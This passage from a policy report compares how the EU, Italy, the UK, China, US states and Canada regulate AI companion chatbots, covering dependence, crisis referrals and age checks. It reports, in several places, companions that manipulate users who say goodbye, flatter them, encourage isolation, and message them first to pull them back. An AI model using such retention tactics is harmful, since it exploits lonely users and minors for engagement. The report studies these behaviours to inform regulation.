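If the law passes, the authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act would supervise chatbots, and those that enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, would supervise social media. The Commission promises to investigate violations within 90 days, according to Telecompaper's *EU presents plans for online age checks in new Kids Act legislation*. That would be fast for a case that depends on months of conversation. Galissaire warns that coordination will matter, because one product could fall under several laws at once. Snapchat is a clear example of such a product,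 since it is a social media platform with a built-in chatbot, My AI.

### What EU law already forbids

The EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions as of May 2026, according to Negreiro and Anaç (2026), who wrote for the European Parliament's research service. The closest thing to one is Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025 and protects adults as well as children. It bans two practices that matter here:

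- using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision
- exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation

In both cases the AI must also materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a companion that hinted it had one more thing to say when people tried to leave kept them chatting 82 seconds longer than a neutral reply did. The technique is arguably manipulative, and it changed what people did, but a regulator would struggle to call an extra 82 seconds a significant harm. It would have to show that the harm built up over many nights, for instance through lost sleep, and nobody has yet measured that.

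*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report from the European consumer organisation BEUC, also finds Article 5 of limited use against companions, because the practices it bans are hard to define and the requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm. The report draws on tests of Replika, Character.AI and My AI.

Another gap in the ban on exploiting vulnerability is that it does not mention loneliness or grief. The ban clearly covers children, and it could cover people whose mental illness counts as a disability. A lawyer could argue that isolation is a specific social situation under the Act, but the examples in the Act's introduction are people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities.

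### Italy's case against Replika

Data protection law has so far had more effect on an AI companion company than the AI Act has. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's owner, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' personal data, out of concern for children and emotionally fragile people. Replika asked for a name, an email address and a gender at sign-up, but did not check users' ages.

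In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data, had not properly explained its practices and had no effective age checks, even though Luka said it excluded minors. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika.

Data law can be a powerful way to regulate AI companions. A companion can't work without processing what the user tells it, so an order to stop processing is close to an order to stop the service. In the Replika case, the Garante did not need to prove that the app had made anybody dependent.

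This approach is limited because a company with a proper legal basis, a clear privacy notice and good age checks could satisfy all three complaints and still sell adults a companion that begs them not to leave. The 2023 order came in the same month that Luka removed erotic role-play, which upset many users. The timing doesn't prove that the order caused the change, but a regulator that acts suddenly against a companion should consider the effect on people attached to it.

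### Hong Wu's case for a duty of care

Hong Wu, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that these gaps have a common cause. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026), EU law protects individual rights and regulates products, and neither approach suits harms that arise from a relationship.

Rules that protect a user's rights may not prevent harm to his relationships. Owen may have agreed to every use of his data and still have lost his friends. The law also tends to treat vulnerability as a fixed trait such as age, although it can emerge during use. By winter, Owen was vulnerable in a way he had not been when he downloaded the app. Finally, approving a product is different from overseeing something more like continuous care. A toy that is safe in the shop will usually be safe a month later, but a companion's effect depends on what it and the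 user have said to each other since.

Wu's remedy is a "relational duty of care", which would arise when a user is in serious need and would fall mainly on the company operating the app. It would differ from the duty a doctor owes a patient. Only one of the four types of companion AI that Wu distinguishes is legally a medical device. Courts and regulators would use the duty to interpret existing safety standards and fundamental rights, so it might not require a new law.

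This describes the problem well, and the KIDS Act would deal with only part of it. Monitoring after release is a step towards continuous oversight, but the Act still uses age to decide whom to protect. Wu's duty could protect Owen too. But a company can owe a duty to people in serious need only if it can identify them, which means watching for distress in everyone's private conversations. The duty might also arise too late, since the best time to help Owen was probably in the autumn, before his need was serious.

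### The United Kingdom

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers a chatbot only if the service fits one of the Act's existing categories. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, said in an open letter in November 2024 that a service is covered if users can share content with each other, including characters they have made, or if it searches more than one website or database. Services that publish AI-generated pornography must also check users' ages.

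Character.AI should therefore be covered, because its users publish characters for others to talk to. An assistant that searches the web may be covered as a search service. But a companion that talks to each user privately, does not search the web and produces no pornography can fall outside the Act. These distinctions have little to do with risk, since a private companion may well encourage a stronger bond than a search tool.

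In February 2026 the government announced that it would close this gap by amending the Crime and Policing Bill, so that all chatbot providers would have duties over illegal content. It also said it would consult on restricting children's use of chatbots. The amendment would apply to a chatbot that encouraged suicide, because encouraging suicide is a crime in the UK. It would do little about dependence, because messages that can foster it, such as telling a lonely user that the chatbot missed them, are legal.

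Even for the services it covers, the Act mostly concerns harmful content. Its strictest duties to children deal with pornography and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. As with Australia's industry codes, an AI companion could comply with these duties and still discourage a child from seeing friends.

Ofcom has begun to examine users' relationships with chatbots. On 24 November 2026 it published a discussion paper and supporting research, titled *Artificial Intimacy*, on how people in the UK use AI companions and what that could mean for online safety. The paper imposes no duties, and Ofcom could not extend the Act to private companions by itself. But the paper could help Parliament decide whether to regulate how chatbots form relationships as well as what they produce.

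### China's draft rules

China's draft rules addressed dependence in more detail than any of these laws. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025), the country's internet regulator, published them on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. They covered services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication to interact emotionally with people.

The draft barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction. Providers had to assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene if someone showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction. After two hours of continuous use, the service had to remind the user to take a break. Companions also had to let people leave easily, which would have prohibited at least the cruder attempts to keep users talking after they said goodbye.

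It is easy to check whether a service shows a reminder after two hours of continuous use, but heavy users can miss it. Someone who chats for an hour and fifty minutes and then takes a break could do this five times a day without seeing the reminder. It will also appear to users who have no problem, such as someone enjoying a long story.

If a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, the draft required a human to take over the conversation and the company to contact a guardian or emergency contact. This would address a real failure, but it needs a lot of people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the share were the same on a companion service with 10 million weekly users, and each person needed half an hour:

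0.0015 × 10,000,000 × 0.5 hours = 7,500 hours a week

That is about 190 full-time staff, before allowing for false alarms, nights or training. Character.AI told eSafety that it had 37 safety staff. A company might respond by hiring poorly trained people or by having its chatbots avoid the subject, which could leave some users with nowhere to raise it. Some users would also stop speaking openly if they knew that the app might call their parents.

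### What China adopted

Five Chinese agencies, including the internet regulator and the police ministry, issued the final rules on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China.

Unlike the draft, the final text covers only *continuous* emotional interaction, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026). That should exclude a customer service bot that apologises for a late parcel. It may also exclude an assistant that someone confides in once, but it is less clear whether it excludes one that someone confides in every night. The KIDS Act would avoid this ambiguity by naming general chatbots.

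China's rules require safety assessments and measures against addiction, with extra protection for minors and elderly people, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotions or promote harmful habits. Providers that don't comply are liable, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The agencies revised the draft before adopting it, so the April text needs to be checked before the draft's two-hour reminder and human takeover provisions are quoted as current law.

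The Chinese scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) argue that the final rules define key concepts poorly and should distinguish companies that provide a service directly from those that do so indirectly. They also criticise the rules for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and want them to consider mental state too. That would cover people like Owen, who is neither a child nor elderly, but the company would again have to judge his state of mind from his messages.

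China's draft rules did not cover products aimed at users abroad, as Geopolitechs explains in *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, and the final rules also cover only services for the public in China. Talkie is the overseas app of a Chinese company, MiniMax, and its companions responded manipulatively to 57% of goodbyes in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues. Its foreign users would have to rely on their own countries' laws.

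### Defining dependence and proving compliance

| Text | Status | Treatment of dependence | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed | Bars simulated relationships likely to create it in minors | Assess risk before release, then monitor |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Covered only if manipulation or exploitation is likely to cause significant harm | Avoid the banned practices |
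| UK Online Safety Act | In force | Not among the listed harms | Assess and reduce risks from illegal and harmful content |
| China's draft | Superseded | Barred inducing it as a design goal | Detect dependent users and intervene |
| China's final rules | In force | Requires measures against addiction | Carry out safety assessments |

None of these texts appears to set a point at which attachment becomes dependence, and researchers could not give lawmakers one. The texts differ mainly in what has to be shown. The test in China's draft was what the company intended, in the KIDS Act it is what a design is likely to do, and in the AI Act it is whether significant harm is likely.

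A rule about design goals would probably not have caught the sycophantic update to ChatGPT in April 2025, because OpenAI does not seem to have set out to make anyone dependent. A rule about likely effects would have required the company to explain why it released the update after expert testers felt something was off. Article 5 would have required a regulator to show that the flattery was manipulative or exploited a vulnerability, and that significant harm was at least reasonably likely.

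A legal test based on likely effects therefore suits dependence best, provided regulators say what evidence they will accept. They could reasonably ask a provider to test how its chatbot responds when users say goodbye or mention friends, and then to randomly assign users a warmer or plainer version and compare the results. If children given the plainer version saw more of their friends, the provider would have to justify keeping the warmer one. Finding no difference after six months would be much better evidence of compliance than a policy document, although the comparison could still miss harm to a small group.

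## Laws and enforcement in the United States and Canada

Most US rules for AI companions come from the states. Twelve had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California and New York have gone furthest. Each passed a modest law on reminders and crisis referrals in 2025, then a much stricter one for children in 2026. New York's new law bans certain chatbot features, while California's requires companies to assess and reduce the risks to children and lets families sue.

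### Reminders and crisis referrals

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. ChatGPT and Gemini can fit this definition, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for legislators. The law exempts customer service bots and video game characters.

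A company must have a published protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must tell users that it is not one. At least every three hours, the company must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. To recover the $1,000, they don't have to put a dollar value on their distress, but they still have to show that the violation injured them.

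New York's first law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts, refer the user to help, and interrupt long sessions with notices (Flack Broadcasting, *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, 2025). According to Pluribus News, legislators took the law from broader bills but left out two of their stronger measures, parental permission for minors and liability for chatbots that promote self-harm.

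These laws address a failure to refer people to help, for which three of the four companies that eSafety questioned had no clear practice. They do much less about dependence. Maya could talk to Iris for two hours and fifty minutes every night without seeing California's reminder, and Iris could plead with her each time she left. A company that never asks users their age may also be able to say it didn't know she was a minor. But the crisis duties apply to users of any age, so these weaker laws are the only ones of the four that do much for an adult like Owen.

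### New York's ban on unsafe features

New York's legislature passed S 9051 in June 2026 with no votes against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) sets a start date of 1 January 2027, and the Associated Press gives the same date (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June instead and an approval memo that might have changed the date, but the January date has much better support.

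The law bans 12 kinds of feature, although some coverage called it a ban on companion chatbots for children. It applies to nearly any chatbot that holds an open-ended conversation. A customer service bot or a research tool is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics, so ChatGPT appears to be covered.

A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human or has feelings, imply a personal relationship, make emotional appeals, flatter the minor, or encourage secrecy or isolation. The ban also covers sexually explicit material and anything that promotes suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse.

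New York's rule is much easier to apply than Australia's clause on dependence. If Iris tells Maya that it will miss her but that she should go to the cinema, the reply is probably lawful in Australia, but in New York it would count against the company because Iris claims to have feelings. The Attorney General would not need to show that Maya became dependent, or even that she stayed at home.

Because the law is so simple, it also covers a good deal of harmless conversation. It bans responses framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, so a chatbot that tells a pupil it prefers her second opening paragraph may break the law. It also bans suggestions that the chatbot is a fictional human character, which could rule out playing a nervous customer to help a 17-year-old practise for a shop job. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, told the Associated Press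 that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

Two of the bans could make a chatbot less safe. One prohibits unsolicited questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. If a boy writes that he isn't going to school tomorrow, a sensible adult would ask whether something has upset him, but a cautious company might stop its chatbot from asking.

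The other covers the use of personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before. It has no safety exception. If Maya gave away her guitar the day after disclosing suicidal thoughts, the chatbot would apparently have to respond as if she had never disclosed them. The new law expressly preserves New York's earlier law, which requires a crisis protocol, but the chatbot could apply that protocol only to what she had written that day. The Attorney General can make rules under the new law and should address this problem early.

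### Age checks and penalties in New York

A company may offer the banned features only to users it has verified are adults. It can't rely on a user's own statement that they are an adult, though it can accept one that they are under 18. Owen would therefore have to pass an age check to keep Iris as she is. The company must offer more than one way to verify age, including one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company, and it must delete the information collected immediately after the check.

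Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. An earlier draft also let individuals sue, according to BillTrack50 (2026). A court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, and can impose penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

The text does not define a single violation. Suppose 1,000 children each receive ten banned messages:

- If each child counts once, the maximum is 1,000 × $25,000 = $25 million.
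- If each message counts, it is 10,000 × $25,000 = $250 million.

The first reading seems more natural, because the law prohibits *providing a feature* to a user. Even so, $25 million is nearly five months of Character.AI's subscription and advertising revenue at the August 2026 rate.

### California's duty to reduce risk

In 2025 California legislators passed AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using any AI companion that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it would in effect ban the technology for minors, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064*. He promised a new bill, and on 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine.

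SB 1119 comes closer than any other US law, in force or forthcoming, to a duty of care for companion chatbots. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) requires a company that allows child users to assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. The company must then take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it finds. Most of these duties start on 1 July 2027.

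The law also sets defaults that only a parent can change:

- The chatbot does not carry a child's earlier conversations into new ones, except where safety or basic settings require it. The rule is somewhat looser from age 16.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A session lasts no more than an hour, and a child gets no more than two hours a day across all of one company's chatbots.

Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or claiming a special understanding of the child. The last of these covers Iris's remark that Maya's friends will never know her the way it does. The ban on discouraging breaks should cover most of the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. Because the law requires only "reasonable measures", wording that New York's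 law lacks, a company with a good safeguard should not be in breach if the safeguard misses one bad message.

If a child seems about to attempt suicide, California law requires the chatbot company to either tell a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes alerts to parents as mandatory, but the final text of the law gives companies this choice. The choice is sensible because some children are in danger at home, and others would stop confiding in a chatbot that might alert their parents. After an alert, a death or serious self-harm, the company must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Those records could settle questions that have been hard to resolve in existing lawsuits, such as whether the user or the chatbot first brought up suicide.

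### Who can sue in California

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue for damages. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress so, as in Australia, dependence alone may not be enough.

Families can sue over missing safeguards but not directly over a poor risk assessment. The safeguards must relate to the risks the company has identified, which gives it some reason not to search thoroughly for risks. Prosecutors can act against a careless assessment, but only if they learn of it.

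The law requires independent audits to begin by 2029 but exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. Character.AI, the best-known companion company, earns roughly $64 million a year from subscriptions and adverts, so it would be exempt. The June draft required annual audits and gave qualified researchers access to audit data. The final law requires audits every two years and drops the researchers' access, which is a loss for a field that depends heavily on companies' own figures.

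The new law may also leave a six-month gap in the special duties towards known minors. It deletes SB 243's version of those duties, including the three-hour reminder, apparently from 1 January 2027, the usual start date for California laws. The replacements start six months later. SB 243's crisis protocol and right to sue remain in force throughout.

| Law | Whom it protects | Main requirement | Who can enforce it | Start |
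|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | All users, with extra duties to known minors | Crisis referrals and reminders | Injured users | January 2026 |
| New York's first law | All users | Crisis referrals and notices | The state | November 2025 |
| New York S 9051 | Minors and users of unchecked age | No unsafe features | Attorney General | January 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Minors, and everyone if the company doesn't determine age | Assess and reduce risks | Prosecutors and harmed children | Mostly July 2027 |

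### States that sue under older laws

State attorneys general have sued AI companies without waiting for the new laws. Levy reports that in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Pennsylvania had already sued Character.AI over chatbots that posed as licensed doctors, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

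These older laws also protect adults, and states can already use them. They work well against a chatbot that claims to have a medical licence, because that claim is plainly false, but less well against dependence, because a companion chatbot can make someone dependent without saying anything false about what it is.

### The federal government

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, began an inquiry into how large technology companies protect children who use chatbots. The Record's *California enacts age verification chatbot laws* links the inquiry to the suicides of children who had discussed self-harm with chatbots. The FTC used its power to order companies to answer questions for a study. These orders resemble eSafety's transparency notices. Such a study does not itself lead to fines, but the FTC can use what it learns to bring cases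 later. The inquiry had not produced a duty to test chatbots by 30 November 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) noted that no federal law specifically requires companies to test for harm to children or guard against it.

Congress is considering several bills. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, but it had not passed as of June. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April, would let parents set time limits and switch off notifications. The House has passed a package of online safety bills for children. A Senate committee has since advanced four proposals of its own on addictive design and chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, and several senators have called the House package "toothless".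 The two chambers would have to agree on one text before any bill became law.

President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and in December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law to override them. Under the order, the draft should leave child-safety laws in place, which should spare S 9051 and SB 1119. SB 243 and New York's first law also protect adults, so the exception covers them less clearly. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and both governors signed their new laws after Trump issued the order.

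### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government has proposed a single national law, Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which Marc Miller, the minister responsible, introduced on 10 June 2026. According to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-34* (2026), the bill would be the first Canadian legislation to regulate AI chatbots directly. It would also set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, with a possible exemption for services that protect children well, and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the rules.

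The bill defines a chatbot service as one that is publicly available over the internet, responds to ordinary language in an adaptive, human-like way, and can simulate a sustained human-like relationship across sessions. Its output must also not be fully determined in advance, which excludes bots that pick from prepared answers.

The test depends on what a chatbot can do, so a general-purpose assistant that retains information about its users between sessions should be covered however its owner markets it. A companion that retains nothing might not be, because a relationship is hard to sustain without memory. That exclusion would be strange, since memory had little effect on attachment in Kirk's trial. The Canadian Parliament could fix this by covering any chatbot that simulates a relationship, whether or not the relationship continues between sessions.

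Chatbot services would have a duty to act responsibly, with specific obligations in a crisis and for certain harmful behaviours. Deciding when a company should contact the police is difficult. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to the California committee's analysis, OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but it had not told Canadian police. If companies had to report every violent message, police would be overwhelmed with fiction and jokes, but a rule limited to explicit plans could miss similar cases.

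The bill was at first reading in June, shortly before Parliament's summer break. Members had not yet debated it or studied it in committee, so its wording could still change a good deal.

### Age checks, lost benefits and conflicting laws

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that also opposed parts of Australia's bill, accepts that recent deaths show a need for regulation. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators are copying bad ideas from social media law, especially age checks for everyone. To prove they are adults, users may have to give more personal information than the chatbot would otherwise have had.

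ITIF would prefer a "child flag" that parents could switch on when setting up a device and that would identify the user to apps as a child. California's system is fairly similar. Companies there must first request the user's age bracket from the device's operating system or app store, and The Record reports that the state's age law does not require photo identification. The main difference is that ITIF's flag would be optional, so it would protect only children whose parents switched it on. In eSafety's survey, fewer than half of the parents whose child had used a companion knew that the child had done so. California's version therefore seems better, though a child using an old phone registered to an adult would get past both.

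Ambrose also worries that strict rules will cut children off from useful tools. A study by the research organisation RAND, which Yanes (2026) cites in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Both states let minors use chatbots, but a company can avoid most of California's duties by barring children, and some companies probably will do so.

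ITIF is right to doubt warning labels, which barely changed anyone's mind in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Experiments on flattery had mixed results, but ITIF goes too far in calling sycophancy a scapegoat. It also objects to time limits. No trial has yet randomly assigned people to long or short daily use, so California's choice of two hours is a guess, although a reasonable one.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, replies that the alternative to regulation is relying on companies' promises. It cites a finding that companies had kept only about half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, and leaked documents showing that Meta trained chatbots to message users first to bring them back. In October 2026 Common Sense Media found that OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers did not reliably direct users in crisis to a hotline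 or a professional. The group argues that a required risk assessment would probably have caught this before release. That seems likely for such a basic failure, provided the company tested long conversations as well as single messages.

Both organisations want Congress to act, partly because companies now face different rules in each state. A company can manage most of the differences between California and New York by following the stricter rule. But California lets a chatbot use its memory of earlier conversations to keep a child safe, and New York apparently does not, so a company that built one national product around the stricter rule would have to give up that safeguard.

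### Free speech and the courts

New York's law is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than California's because it forbids chatbots to express opinions to minors on any subject. American courts are very suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content. The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on age checks for pornography helps defend the law's ban on sexual material, but not its ban on opinions. The Garcia case left open whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

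Under both new laws, if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force. A court could therefore strike down New York's ban on opinions but leave its bans on secrecy and simulated feelings in place. California's requirement that companies refer people in crisis to help is probably the least likely to be struck down, because it mainly requires companies to give users accurate information.

As of 30 October, two days after Hochul signed S 9051, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling, regulation or enforcement action under it.

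### How to find out whether the laws work

The first official figures on SB 243 will come after July 2027, when companies must begin reporting annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how often they referred users to crisis services. As with the complaints eSafety counted, more referrals will not necessarily mean more harm, and the figures will not show whether users contacted those services.

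A comparison between states would be more useful. New York's law does not apply to users outside the state, so from January a teenager in Buffalo should have a plainer chatbot than one across the border in Erie, Pennsylvania. Researchers could survey teenagers in both places before and after the change about how much time they spend with friends, how they sleep and whether they have told an adult about a problem. If the New York teenagers started spending more time with friends and the Pennsylvania teenagers did not, that would be good evidence that the law helped.

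This comparison only works if companies treat the two states differently. Tech Times expects them to apply the strictest state's rules nationwide, which would extend New York's protections to children elsewhere but leave no comparison group. The survey would also need a first round before the law takes effect on 1 January, less than four weeks away.
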